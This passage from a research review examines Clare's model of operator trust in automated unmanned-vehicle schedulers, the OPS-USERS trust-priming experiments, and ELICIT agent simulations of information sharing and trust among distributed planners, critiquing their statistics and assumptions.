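The model probably exaggerates the harm done by too much trust. A simulated operator with complete trust still adds about 1.9 search tasks every two minutes, and Clare's curve gives that operator a contribution of about −0.7 cells per second. If trust stayed at that level throughout, the model predicts that the vehicles would cover about 47% of the map. Yet the real obedient operator's vehicles covered 56.2%, even though that operator added no search tasks.

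One possible explanation is that operators in the worst missions replanned too rarely, so their vehicles kept following old schedules, whereas the obedient operator accepted each new one. The model cannot show this difference because replanning in it takes time but does not improve the search. The test with the obedient operator still supports the general point about over-trust, since ordinary operators covered more ground than the obedient one on average, and the best covered far more.

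Daly's results also give reason to doubt the model's vicious circle at low trust. In the model, a busy operator who sees poor results intervenes more. But when Daly's participants had reason to doubt their software, the busier ones accepted more of its recommendations than those with time to spare. Clare acknowledges that people tend to rely on automation when they are busy, and that the model leaves this out. An overloaded officer who distrusts the planner might therefore stop correcting it. That would also lead to poor results, but telling the officer to intervene less, which would help in the vicious circle, would not fix them.

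### How well the model fits the data

Clare compared the model with three sets of data. The first came from the missions used to build the model. The second came from 31 other people using the same simulator in 10-minute missions with a heavier workload. Their vehicles travelled five times faster, they had twice as many targets, and they were prompted to consider a new schedule every 30 or 45 seconds.

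The third set came from a different simulator, in a search-and-rescue exercise that Gao, Clare and colleagues analysed in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*. Pairs of people supervised 24 robots looking for victims in a building. Participants could take manual control of a robot, and many said afterwards that the planner kept sending robots back to places already explored. Those who seldom took control found the fewest victims, but those who took control most often did no better than those who did so moderately often.

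Clare divided each set into two or three groups and fitted the model to each group's average. The table gives the range of R² across the groups, which is the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for:

| Data | Area covered or victims found | Search tasks or manual control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original missions | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Heavier workload | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
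| Search and rescue | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.23 to 0.96 | No comparable data |

The close fits in the first column provide little evidence about trust. The area covered can only rise, and it levels off as the vehicles run out of new ground, so any model with that general shape will fit well. Clare's equation for the search matched the obedient operator's mission with an R² of 0.99 even when the operator's contribution was set to zero and the trust equations had no effect.

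Trust had even less influence on coverage in the missions with a heavier workload. For these, Clare set the planner's speed at 30 cells per second but left the operator's largest possible contribution at 2. The fitted time constants for trust were about 26 and 33 minutes, but the missions lasted only 10 minutes, so the simulated operators' trust hardly had time to change. Clare had also redrawn the curve that links trust to search tasks, which helps explain why the model reproduced search tasks so much better than in the original missions.

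The second column is a better test because the model links trust directly to interventions. In the original missions, the model reproduced the difference between the best and worst groups, with the best intervening more often. But it poorly reproduced how the number of search tasks changed during a mission, and it accounted for almost none of the variation in replanning.

The search-and-rescue data gave the most encouraging result. Participants in the two more active groups took manual control increasingly often at first and then settled down, as one would expect if they were adjusting to what they saw. The model followed this pattern closely. However, Clare simplified the exercise by treating each pair as two separate operators with half the victims each, and had to estimate workload from the time spent in manual control. The most active participants reported more time pressure than the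 others but no greater workload overall, which is limited support for the idea that overload cancelled out the benefit of their extra effort.

In all three cases, Clare chose values for initial trust, expectations and delays that made the model fit the data, so a good fit shows that the model can reproduce a result but not that it could have predicted it. Even with values chosen separately for each of the 60 original missions, simulated final coverage accounted for only 54% of the variation in actual final coverage. Clare later tested the model more strictly by predicting the effects of priming before running the experiment.

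### Doubts about the assumptions

#### One number for trust

Clare's model has a single number for trust, so a problem with one of the planner's tasks would lower trust in everything the planner does. The officer would then intervene more in all its tasks, when the sensible response would be to check only the one with the problem.

It is also uncertain whether the simulated number represents trust, because none of the three data sets includes trust ratings taken during the missions. The number links disappointing results to more frequent intervention, and it could equally represent dissatisfaction with the search or a wish for a better score. Calling it trust is reasonable given what participants said about the planners, but the model's fit to the data does not show that it is trust.

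#### The planner takes the blame

The simulated operator blames the planner for every shortfall, whereas a real officer might blame bad weather, a lost data link or a difficult target. In the two-headquarters case, the search in the south might slow down because North's officer had taken one of the shared vehicles. Clare's equations would then lower the South officer's trust in the South planner, although that planner did nothing wrong. The model has no second planner and no colleague, so it cannot represent this situation.

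An earlier version of the model did separate the planner's capability from overall performance. It estimated capability from the number of tasks the planner left unassigned, because some operators had complained about tasks left waiting while vehicles seemed idle. Clare removed this part after finding that the model fitted coverage, workload and the main interventions equally well without it. The equal fit is a fair reason to simplify the model, but it leaves open whether operators made the distinction, and the complaints suggest that some did.

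Under this assumption, a better search can end with less trust in the planner. As the vehicles search the map, they have fewer new cells left to find, so the rate falls however good the planner is. The operator's expectation follows with a delay, so it stays above the perceived rate. With Clare's fitted values and a steady combined speed of 3.6 cells per second, the equations give a gap that settles at about 16% and a perceived capability of about 0.40. At 4.9 cells per second, the vehicles run short of new cells sooner, and the gap settles at about 22% and perceived capability at about 0.24.

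An experienced officer would know that finding new ground gets harder towards the end of a search, and would not trust the planner less because of it. A better version of the model might compare performance with what is still possible, for example by dividing the search rate by the share of the map still unsearched.

#### Values from one simulator

Clare had to re-estimate the model's values for each new data set, and some of the estimates are hard to interpret. In the original missions, the best group had an initial trust of 26% and a trust time constant of 60 seconds, compared with 91% and 445 seconds for the worst group. Clare takes this as support for the hypothesis that the best operators started with lower trust and adjusted it faster.

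Other values from the same fits are less convincing. The initial expectation was 4 cells per second for the worst group and 6.25 for the best, but 9.8 for all the missions. The delay in perceiving performance was 220 seconds for the worst group and 210 for the best, but 150 for all the missions. The average for all the missions can lie outside the range of the best and worst groups only if the missions in between are unusual. It seems more likely that several combinations of values fit the data about equally well, so no single value should be treated as a fact about the operators. When Clare fitted the missions one at a time, the trust time constant ranged from one second to 20 minutes.

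The curve that converts search tasks into a contribution has a similar weakness. Clare fitted its four adjustable values to only three points: the worst missions, the best missions, and all the missions together, which include the other two groups. Clare also treated a correlation as a cause. Operators who added more search tasks covered more ground, but they also made decisions faster, and skill could explain both.

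This matters because the curve affects the results more than trust does. When Clare changed the model's values by 10% one at a time, the midpoint of this curve had the largest effect on coverage, up to 7%. Initial trust changed coverage by about 3%.

These weaknesses limit what a designer can do with the model. It can help show which quantities affect one another, in what order, and where an intervention might have unwanted effects. Its numbers apply to simulated missions with volunteers at a university. Clare recommends it only for gradual changes to existing systems, because a new kind of system would have no data for fitting the model.

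### Inferring trust from behaviour

Clare's model calculates trust from performance and then predicts what the operator will do. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, also uses the person's actions as an input. It treats trust as not directly observable and estimates it from a robot's recent performance, the supervisor's interventions and occasional trust ratings. It assigns probabilities to different levels of trust and updates them as the work goes on.

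A designer could use Clare's model to compare planners before anyone has worked with them. OPTIMo needs a person at the controls, but it can learn how that person behaves, and the spread of its probabilities shows how uncertain its estimate of that person's trust is. If South's officer overrode three schedules in ten minutes, OPTIMo could immediately lower its estimate of the officer's trust, whereas Clare's model would still calculate trust from the search results alone.

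Such an estimate, like a log of accepted plans, can measure reliance instead of trust. To avoid this, the program would need the officer's orders and workload among its inputs.

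## Experiments with one supervisor and a decentralised machine planner

Clare ran an experiment to test the scheduling model's predictions by trying to raise and lower operators' trust. It used OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), the simulator that produced most of the model's data. Researchers at MIT and the company Aurora Flight Sciences developed the simulator. Its design limits what operators can do when they distrust the planner.

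### How the vehicles divide the work

Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe the planner in detail. Each vehicle carries its own copy of the planning program, and the copies share out the tasks by a procedure that resembles an auction. It has two phases, which repeat until the assignments stop changing:

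1. Each vehicle selects the tasks that are worth most to it and bids for them. Its bid for a task is the number of points the task would add to the score of its own plan.
2. Neighbouring vehicles compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching an inlet would add 8 points to an aircraft's plan and 5 to the boat's, so the aircraft wins the task. If the aircraft already had a task on the far side of the map, the detour might reduce its gain to 3 points, and the boat would win.

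The vehicles need to exchange only their bids to share out tasks, not their positions or routes. Four vehicles can divide ten tasks in less than a second, and they can keep working if they lose contact with the ground station. The procedure guarantees that no two vehicles take the same task, as long as each vehicle's messages can reach all the others, directly or through a relay.

Vehicles with time to spare between tasks search for new targets. The planner divides the map into cells and gives each one a probability of containing an undiscovered target. It lowers that probability when a vehicle looks at the cell:

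new probability = old probability × (1 − share of the cell seen)

If a cell has a 20% chance of containing a target, that chance drops to 10% once a vehicle has searched half of the cell. The probability can rise again because targets move, so vehicles sometimes return to areas they have already searched. This may help them find targets, but it doesn't increase the area covered, which is the main measure in Clare's work.

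Each vehicle chooses the route most likely to reveal new targets, but it compares only routes of four waypoints because the calculation grows exponentially with route length. The planner can therefore overlook a large unsearched area that is far away.

### One replanning cycle

A cycle might begin when a vehicle finds a tank. The operator labels the tank friendly, hostile or unknown and gives it a priority. The operator also notices that no vehicle has visited the north-west corner of the map, and adds a search task there.

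A program at the ground station then works out a schedule that includes as many of the tasks as possible. If the new schedule scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button marked "Replan" flashes green and an alert sounds. The operator can also press the button at any other time.

Pressing it opens a screen that compares the current schedule with the proposed one, showing how much ground each would cover and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it includes. If the proposal leaves out a task in the north-west corner, the operator can drag it into the schedule. The planner then tries to fit it in, perhaps by dropping another task. If there is too little time or fuel, or if more important tasks take precedence, the planner removes it again.

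Finally, the operator accepts a new schedule or keeps the old one. If the operator accepts, the vehicles receive a prioritised list of tasks. They then hold their auction to decide which vehicle does each task, so the operator approves the tasks but not how they are assigned.

Operators who distrusted the planner could reject its schedules, but they could not take over and assign vehicles to tasks themselves. This was a common source of frustration. In the trust experiment, 35% of participants wrote that they wanted to make these assignments.

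### Answering the planner's prompts

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied the effect of more frequent prompts from the planner. Thirty-one people each ran three 10-minute missions, in which the planner prompted them to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and poorer performance. People who did not follow the timing of the prompts tended to do worse, as did those with negative attitudes to unmanned aircraft. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and do better.

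Only nine of the 31 participants consistently considered new schedules when prompted, and even these cooperative participants changed about a third of the schedules. Whether they appear trusting or sceptical depends on whether one counts the prompts they answered or the schedules they changed. Their behaviour is close to what a designer would want from calibrated trust, although it is not a measure of trust.

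Cummings and colleagues compared these nine people with an obedient operator, who accepted every schedule. The nine found over 20% more targets at every prompting interval, and up to 50% more. They covered up to 30% more ground when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds, but no more when prompted every 120 seconds. They made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked known targets or how many hostile targets the vehicles destroyed. A person could therefore improve the search, where the planner was short-sighted, but not the tasks that depended on fast calculation or fixed rules.

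The 50% figure describes what the nine most cooperative operators achieved, so it does not estimate what an ordinary operator adds. The researchers left out the other 22 people because the nine had performed significantly better. The comparison does not show whether cooperation made the nine better or whether more capable people found it easier to keep up with the prompts.

The nine cooperative operators covered significantly less ground with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, and about the same at 45 seconds as at 120. These results also complicate the finding, which Clare cites, that operators did best with prompts every 30 to 45 seconds. The best interval may depend on the mission, and 30 seconds was too short for this one.

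### Choosing the planner's objectives

Another way to deal with a planner whose priorities seem wrong is to change how it scores schedules. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators do this during a mission. Operators could choose one objective at a time or combine several with equal weight. Clare later used the missions of the 30 participants to build the scheduling model.

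Operators rated their confidence and their own performance highest when they could combine objectives. They also had better awareness of the situation and more spare mental capacity, and changed the objectives less often. But they did not perform significantly better in the mission.

In a smaller experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues review, control over the planner again made people feel better about the work without measurably improving the result. Six people planned missions in advance. They trusted the planner's solutions more when they could adjust its objectives, but they produced the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, with an interface that did not allow this. They may have been weighing other things, such as risk, that were not scored.

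### Priming trust with other people's opinions

Clare's trust experiment had 48 participants, nearly all MIT students, who each ran two 20-minute missions. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, published its main findings. The experiment varied three things:

- **What participants read about the planner.** After the tutorial, 16 people read favourable comments from earlier users and 16 read unfavourable ones. The other 16 read nothing.
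- **A reference line on a graph of area covered.** Half of the participants saw a line ending at 53.2% of the map, and half saw one ending at 76.6%. All of them learned in training that the line was the average of earlier users. In fact, the low line was the average of the worst group of earlier missions and the high line that of the best.
- **How promptly the graph showed their own progress.** In one mission it updated at once, and in the other it lagged by two minutes.

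Participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 after a practice mission and every two minutes during the real ones. At the end, they filled in the trust checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

The favourable comments raised trust. During the missions, people who had read them rated their trust in the planner at 5.54 on average, compared with 4.82 for people who had read nothing and 4.46 for those who had read the unfavourable comments. Trust was about one point, or 24.2%, higher among people who had read favourable comments than among those who had read unfavourable ones. The unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing.

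The three groups' scores on the final checklist did not differ significantly, and Clare concludes that the effect of priming had worn off. This conclusion is uncertain because scores varied so much from person to person that a lasting difference could easily go undetected with groups of 16. Readers of the favourable comments still averaged 15.3, against 9.3 for readers of the unfavourable ones, on a scale from −28 to 44.

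The comments may also have changed more than participants' trust. One favourable comment came from a user who "usually just accepted the plan", and an unfavourable one came from a user who had felt the need to "trick it into doing things". Participants could have taken these as advice on how to use the system. If the groups then behaved differently, it could be because they trusted the planner to different degrees or because they were copying earlier users.

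### Equal coverage, but more mistaken attacks

Participants in the trust experiment covered an average of 63.0% of the map, compared with 56.2% for Clare's obedient operator, and the best mission reached 85.0%. However, 16 of the 96 missions (17%) covered less than the obedient operator did. Some operators probably made the search worse by intervening, but it is hard to say how many, because the 56.2% comes from a single mission and another might have covered somewhat more or less.

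The comments participants had read made almost no difference to coverage, which averaged 62.4% after favourable comments, 62.9% after unfavourable ones and 63.7% with no comments. The three groups also found about the same share of the targets.

Maximising coverage was the participants' top priority for only the first five minutes of each mission. Later orders were to search the southern part of the map, then to keep track of the targets already found, and finally to destroy the hostile ones. An operator who followed these orders well might have covered less ground than one who ignored them.

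The groups did differ in one respect, the number of missions with mistaken attacks. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked a hostile one against orders. People who had read the unfavourable comments ran 11 of these missions. Each person ran two missions, so at least six of the 16 people in that group made such a mistake.

Clare thinks the most likely explanation is that these operators had less attention to spare, and so missed an order or mislabelled a target. They took longer than readers of the favourable comments to answer two of the three chat questions, which Clare cites as evidence. But people who had read no comments were just as slow to answer one of those two questions and made few mistaken attacks. The three groups also spent similar shares of their time busy. The unfavourable comments may instead have made people frustrated and careless, or distrust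 of the planner may have drawn their attention away from the targets.

Whatever the cause, lowering trust in the planner seems to have worsened performance on a task that the planner did not perform, since only the operator could identify targets and approve attacks. A commander would be very unlikely to accept more attacks on friendly forces in exchange for a slightly wider search.

### The result for gamers

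Clare, Cummings and Repenning report that, among people who played computer or video games at least once a week, those primed to trust the planner less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. This is the experiment's best-known finding, but their abstract does not give the number of gamers or the result for all participants.

Of the 18 gamers, the five who had read the unfavourable comments covered an average of 66.0% of the map, and the six who had read the favourable ones covered 59.6%. The headline result therefore compares only 11 people, and the difference is 6.4 percentage points, or roughly 10% of the lower figure. The p-value was 0.086, meaning that if the comments had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. Among gamers who saw the low reference line, the p-value was 0.046, but that comparison had only four people in each group.

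Even these p-values probably overstate the evidence. Clare's tests treated each person's two missions as independent, although they are likely to resemble each other. Clare also decided to analyse gamers separately after seeing that they had been less busy and that more of them had by chance been assigned to the group with the low reference line. Anyone who examines enough subgroups can expect to find a few such differences by chance.

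The averages for all participants imply the opposite pattern among non-gamers. Those who had read the unfavourable comments covered about 61.5% of the map, and those who had read the favourable ones about 64%, though Clare found no significant difference between the two groups. If distrust helps gamers because the planner is short-sighted, it is unclear why it did not help non-gamers, who used the same planner.

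The gamers' behaviour gives the finding some support. Those who had read the unfavourable comments asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks. They also seemed to spend less time examining each schedule, though that difference was not significant at the 5% level. They were no busier overall. The best operators in the earlier experiment had behaved in the same way. Gamers who had read the favourable comments made the fewest mouse clicks of any group, averaging 277 per mission, compared with 381 for gamers who had read the unfavourable ones. Non-gamers averaged 343 after favourable comments and 348 after unfavourable ones.

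Clare suggests that gamers are prone to over-trust. They began with more trust than other participants, and the difference disappeared as the missions went on. On this account, the favourable comments encouraged gamers to leave a flawed planner alone, while the unfavourable ones brought their trust closer to what the planner deserved. Clare also suggests that the unfavourable comments reminded gamers of their habit of manipulating a program until it does what they want.

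The second suggestion fits the non-gamers better. Clare compared 15 non-gamers who began with high trust and four who began with low trust, and found no significant differences in how often they replanned or added search tasks, or in how much ground they covered. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a difference. Still, distrust may change what people do only if they also have some idea of how to get better results from the planner. Training could give them that idea without lowering their trust in it.

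Clare, Cummings and Repenning recommend priming operators in training and perhaps again during missions, but this needs a larger experiment first. That experiment should recruit enough gamers and non-gamers, and count mistaken attacks as well as coverage. In their experiment, gamers who had read the unfavourable comments did not make significantly more mistaken attacks than other gamers, but only five missions by gamers included a mistaken attack, which is too few to show that priming is safe.

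### Five people with military experience

The five participants who had served or were serving in the military averaged 0.8 on the final trust checklist, compared with 14.3 for the 43 civilians. The comments they had read do not obviously explain the difference, since three had read the favourable ones and two the unfavourable ones.

Clare suggests that military operators may lose trust faster when they see a machine make poor decisions, because they are used to thinking about the consequences of mistakes. However, the five completed the checklist only at the end, so it cannot show whether they lost trust quickly or had little to begin with. In the experiment on prompts, participants with military experience also held negative views of unmanned vehicles, which suggests that some of the distrust may predate the mission.

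The evidence for any difference is weak. A direct comparison of the two groups gave a p-value of 0.085. A separate analysis found a correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.002, but it seems to have counted each participant twice. The 48 participants each filled in the checklist once, and a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.03 with 48 scores and 0.002 with 96.

### Why the high reference line backfired

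The reference line was another attempt to influence trust. Clare intended the high line to raise expectations, so that performance would seem to fall further short and people would intervene more.

Instead, people who saw the high line reported lower expectations (5.36 out of 7 on average) than those who saw the low one (5.73). They also thought the system was performing worse. The gap between expected and perceived performance was therefore about the same in both groups, and so was trust. The two groups covered almost exactly the same amount of ground.

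Most people could not reach the high line. It represented the best 11 of 60 earlier missions, but participants believed it was the average. Of those who saw it, 79% wrote about feeling pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. Their confidence in their own performance was 30% lower. Some tried harder, some blamed the planner, and one "gave up trying to use" the graph.

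The question about expectations was also a problem, because it asked participants to rate how well they expected the system to be performing at that moment. Someone who has been below the line for ten minutes can reasonably expect to stay below it and still think the system ought to do better. The answers may therefore have measured participants' forecasts instead of their standards, which the model required. The uneven spread of gamers could also have contributed, since gamers tended to rate both expectations and performance higher, and more of them saw the low line.

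When the graph was up to date, participants correctly relabelled 71.4% of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 52.6% when it was delayed. However, average coverage was higher with the delay. The delay did not hide all current information, because shading on the map still showed where the vehicles had recently searched.

### How the predictions turned out

The table compares the coverage that Clare's model predicted with the averages for all participants:

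| Condition | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable comments | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| No comments | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Favourable comments | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Low reference line | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| High reference line | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Up-to-date graph | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Delayed graph | 63.1% | 65.1% |

The model's predictions were accurate where no change was expected, which mostly shows that these participants resembled the earlier ones. It did not predict the effects of the changes. The unfavourable comments and the high line had almost no effect on coverage, and coverage was higher with the delayed graph, although the model had predicted it would be lower. None of the observed differences in coverage was statistically significant.

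Clare argues that the model did predict the results for gamers, since each prediction was within one standard error of what they achieved, but the standard errors are wide because there were so few gamers. The prediction of 68.6% for the unfavourable comments is only just within one standard error of the observed 66.0%, even if each person's two missions count as independent.

The prediction also rested on Clare's false assumption that the unfavourable comments would lower initial trust by 23%, so the model may have predicted coverage roughly correctly for the wrong reason. After the practice mission, gamers who had read the comments trusted the planner slightly more than gamers who had read nothing. Their trust fell below that of the other gamers only during the missions, and the difference was not significant.

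After the experiment, Clare reran the model for the reference line with a smaller change in expectations, and the new prediction fitted the data. This is weak support for the model, because the rerun assumed that the high line had raised expectations by 13%, whereas participants' own ratings showed lower expectations. The 13% was the difference between the groups in the size of the shortfall, which was not significant either.

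Some of the model's assumptions held up better. This was the first experiment on the simulator to record trust during missions, and the ratings changed in line with those assumptions. Expectations stayed above perceived performance, the gap grew to about 10% by the end, and trust declined. Trust started fairly low and stayed low in the missions with the most coverage, but started higher and fell later in those with the least. This agrees with Clare's hypothesis that good operators recognise the planner's limits early, although greater skill could explain both the lower trust and the wider coverage.

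### From one operator to a command network

OPS-USERS is a fair test of how one person works with a planner that can operate without them, though imperfectly. The planner is real software, and researchers have used the same displays to direct small air and ground vehicles. The simulator records every intervention and its effects on the search, so researchers can identify operators who trust the planner but overrule it, or who distrust it but leave it alone.

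In the trust experiment, though, the vehicles' sensors never gave a false detection, and nobody tampered with the network. The command centre consisted of messages sent at set times. Participants had nobody to consult and could lose only their chance of a $100 prize for the best performance. Their trust might have changed differently over weeks of work with real vehicles.

The experiments also leave out other supervisors. Suppose South's officer reads unfavourable comments about the planner and starts adding twice as many search tasks. The search in the south may improve, but the extra tasks could draw shared vehicles away from work that North's officer has already approved. North's officer might also start to doubt South's judgement. An experiment with one operator could measure the improvement in the south, but not these effects on the north.

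The vehicles also had no grounds for rejecting one another's bids, because the auction treats every bid as an honest and accurate statement of what a task is worth. A vehicle that overestimated its remaining fuel could therefore win tasks it was unable to finish.

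## Trust and information sharing among distributed planners

Human planners, unlike the vehicles in the auction, can doubt what a colleague reports. Suppose South's officer reports fog over an inlet near the boundary between the sectors. North's officer, who thinks South's reports are often wrong, may ignore this one and keep an aircraft assigned to the inlet, or send a patrol to check it. North's officer may also stop sending reports to South, perhaps because South has sent few in return.

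Ignoring or withholding a report leaves the two officers planning from different information. Rechecking does the same until the check is finished, although it can also catch an error, as it did for the pilot over Iraq. North schedules the aircraft to stay over the inlet, while South assumes the fog has freed it and schedules it for another search. Each schedule makes sense on its own, but the aircraft cannot follow both.

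Distrust harms a joint plan in this way only if it stops planners from sharing or using information and the plan is worse without that information. The evidence that missing information harms plans is stronger than the evidence that distrust is why it is missing.

Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, give examples of the harm done when information does not reach the people who need it in time. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the general in charge of the military task force told the National Guard to cancel a plan to evacuate the Louisiana Superdome, but did not tell the federal emergency agency, which was more or less ready to carry it out. This delayed the evacuation by at least a day. After the Oslo bombing of 2011, a member of the public gave police a description of the likely attacker and a vehicle licence number. The information took two hours to reach the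 right people, and by then the attacker had begun shooting people on the island of Utøya.

Neither account mentions distrust. People also fail to share information because they are busy, forget, or do not realise who needs it. A missing message looks the same whatever the reason, so researchers have to study sharing and trust separately.

### A puzzle that nobody can solve alone

The Command and Control Research Program sponsored a platform for such studies, the Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust (ELICIT). It is an online game in which players, usually 17, try to identify the attackers, target, location and time in a fictional terrorist plot. The software gives each player four short facts, 68 in all, and no player receives enough to solve the puzzle alone. In one commonly used set, 33 of the facts are relevant and 35 are noise. Players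 can send facts to one another, post them on four websites, read the websites and submit answers.

In the hierarchical version, a coordinator oversees four team leaders, each with three members. Each team works on one of the four questions and can read only its own website. In the networked version, called an edge organisation, anyone can contact anyone else and read every website, and nobody has a fixed role.

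*N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) summarises the main experiments with people. In 26 games at Boston University and the Naval Postgraduate School, half of them played by edge groups, the edge groups shared more information, gave more correct answers, and were faster and more efficient. A later series of 18 games compared five arrangements. Edge groups again shared the most information and also spent the most effort, but groups in which everyone could communicate and some people kept leading roles were more effective. The finer rankings are uncertain because there were only three or four games per arrangement on average.

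These results show that groups do better when they have more ways to share, but they don't show that members trust each other more. An edge player may send more facts just because the software allows it. Although ELICIT has "trust" in its full name, the International C2 Institute's guide to the platform, *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust*, does not list trust among its measures of effectiveness. Those measures cover the correctness and speed of answers, the effort behind them, and how well a group copes with harder problems. Researchers can add surveys, and Powley and Nissen studied trust and mistrust in an ELICIT experiment in 2009.

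The game also tests sense-making, or working out what is going on, more than planning. Manso points out that it has no vehicles or weapons and that players' decisions don't affect the situation. Players who understand the situation differently may submit different answers, but they cannot assign the same aircraft to two places.

### Software agents as players

Each game needs a roomful of people, so the developers built software agents that can play it. *Command & Control in Virtual Environments* (Wynn, Ruddy and Nissen, 2010) describes nearly 50 settings that control an agent's behaviour. One sets the agent's initial trust in each of the other players to high, medium, distrust or no opinion. Others control its trust in websites and how far it returns favours.

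The effect of trust depends on another setting, the agent's propensity to share. When the agent may both post facts and send them directly, the rules include these:

- **Very high propensity:** the agent sends facts to everyone it does not distrust.
- **High propensity:** it leaves out players about whom it has no opinion as well as those it distrusts.
- **Low propensity:** it sends facts only to players on a list of those it must share with.

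At all three levels, the agent sends facts to everyone on the list, even players it distrusts, much like an officer under orders to report to a superior. At the low level, changing an agent's trust in another player therefore does not affect whether it sends that player a fact.

#### Matching agents to people

Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents behave like the individual players in one hierarchical game. The game had 17 positions, three of which were inactive. The researchers set each agent's behaviour using the game's log and a survey of the players, relying on the log where the two disagreed. They then repeatedly ran the agents, compared their actions with the players' and adjusted the settings, stopping after the sixth round because further changes made the match worse.

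By then the agents had performed 541 actions, compared with 532 by the people. The totals were close because agents that did too much offset others that did too little. The coordinator's agent, for example, shared facts 76 times, while the human coordinator did so 29 times. Some of the mismatch may come from how the software counts sharing, since a person could send a fact to several people in one action and an agent could not. The agents also worked on a different set of facts.

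The match provides little evidence about trust, because trust was not among the settings the researchers adjusted, and the agent in their published sample file has no opinion of any player. They also tested the agents against the same game they had used to adjust them, so the result does not show that the agents could predict what those people would do in another game. Alberts reported in a later presentation, *Introduction to ELICIT*, that researchers had compared agents with several hundred people and were still working on validation.

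#### Tests of NATO's maturity model

Manso used agents to test a NATO model that, like the scale of Alberts and Hayes, grades forces by how closely their parts work together. Manso set up its five levels in ELICIT as follows:

- **Conflicted:** the four teams cannot communicate with one another.
- **De-conflicted:** team leaders can also communicate with a go-between.
- **Coordinated:** team leaders report to a coordinator, who reads all four websites and gives the answer for everyone.
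- **Collaborative:** everyone can communicate with everyone else, and the team leaders and a coordinator give the answers.
- **Edge:** everyone can communicate with everyone else, and the most common answers count.

Manso ran 135 games, 27 at each level, varying the mix of slow, average and fast agents. The table shows average results. Effectiveness ranges from 0 to 1, effort efficiency compares effectiveness with the work done, and workload reflects how much information agents received from others.

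| Level | Relevant facts reaching the average agent | Effectiveness | Effort efficiency | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 22% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 23 |
| De-conflicted | 25% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 24 |
| Coordinated | 34% | 0.97 | 0.29 | 32 |
| Collaborative | 100% | 0.99 | 0.13 | 320 |
| Edge | 100% | 0.95 | 0.12 | 320 |

The results support the model's claim that better-connected forces share more information. These forces also agree more closely on the answer, which Manso treats as a mental form of self-synchronization. But better-connected forces did not always use effort more efficiently, and the coordinated level was the most efficient. Sharing everything with everyone also raised the workload tenfold, and at the two best-connected levels, slow agents were so busy with incoming facts that they never looked at the websites.

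The effectiveness scores are hard to compare because success meant something different at each level. At the coordinated level, only the coordinator had to be right. The coordinator received all 68 facts, but each team leader received only 20. This is enough when one person solves a puzzle for everyone, but it would work poorly for distributed planning, in which the team leaders would need the information to make their own parts of the plan.

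Manso did not vary trust. The trust settings in the sample agent file are blank, and the agents were designed to share facts with everyone they could reach. The tests therefore show what each arrangement can achieve when no agent withholds facts.

The results at the coordinated level suggest how much this assumption matters. Coordinated groups of agents did much better than those of people, which ranked fourth of five for effectiveness. A coordinator depends on others to pass facts up, which the agents always did. People may have held facts back, possibly out of distrust, but their results could have other causes. In one human game, for example, the coordinator never submitted an answer.

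Alberts and Vassiliou also used agents to test whether a better sharing policy could make up for a poor structure. They tested every combination of four structures and four policies, such as posting a fact before studying it, on four missions. A traditional hierarchy succeeded only when every team directly received the key facts it needed. When more than half of the facts arrived in the wrong place, even a hierarchy with many links between teams failed under every policy.

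This limits what trust could achieve, because two planners who trust each other completely still need a way to communicate. Agents in the hierarchy also left about 20% of the facts they received unprocessed, while edge agents processed all of theirs. Alberts and Vassiliou attribute this partly to the narrower responsibilities of people in a hierarchy, so ignored information need not be a sign of distrust either. They ran each combination once because the software always gives the same result for the same settings, but a single run cannot show whether slightly different settings would have changed the outcome.

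### Agents that form beliefs about one another

Trust plays a larger part in the model in *A Trust-Based Framework for Information Sharing Behavior in Command and Control Environments* (Chan, Cho and Adalı, 2013). Each agent has a willingness to share information and a competence in telling valuable facts from noise. In the edge arrangement, agents also hold beliefs about each other's willingness and competence, and these beliefs can be wrong.

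The two qualities matter in different ways. A willing but incompetent colleague sends a lot of noise, and a competent but unwilling one sends little of anything. An agent's actual competence can also grow as it learns more:

competence = starting competence + learning rate × share of all facts processed, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that receives few facts therefore improves less at recognising valuable ones.

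#### One step of the update

An agent judges a colleague's competence by counting the valuable and worthless facts that the colleague has sent:

expected competence = valuable facts / (valuable facts + worthless facts)

In the simulations, the counts start at 10 valuable facts and 1 worthless one, so an agent begins by rating a new colleague at 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South's agent then sends North's agent four facts that North's agent judges valuable and five that it judges worthless. The counts rise to 14 and 6:

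expected competence = 14 / (14 + 6) = 0.70

The model also calculates how uncertain this estimate is, using the variance of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about a proportion:

variance = (14 × 6) / (20² × 21) = 0.01

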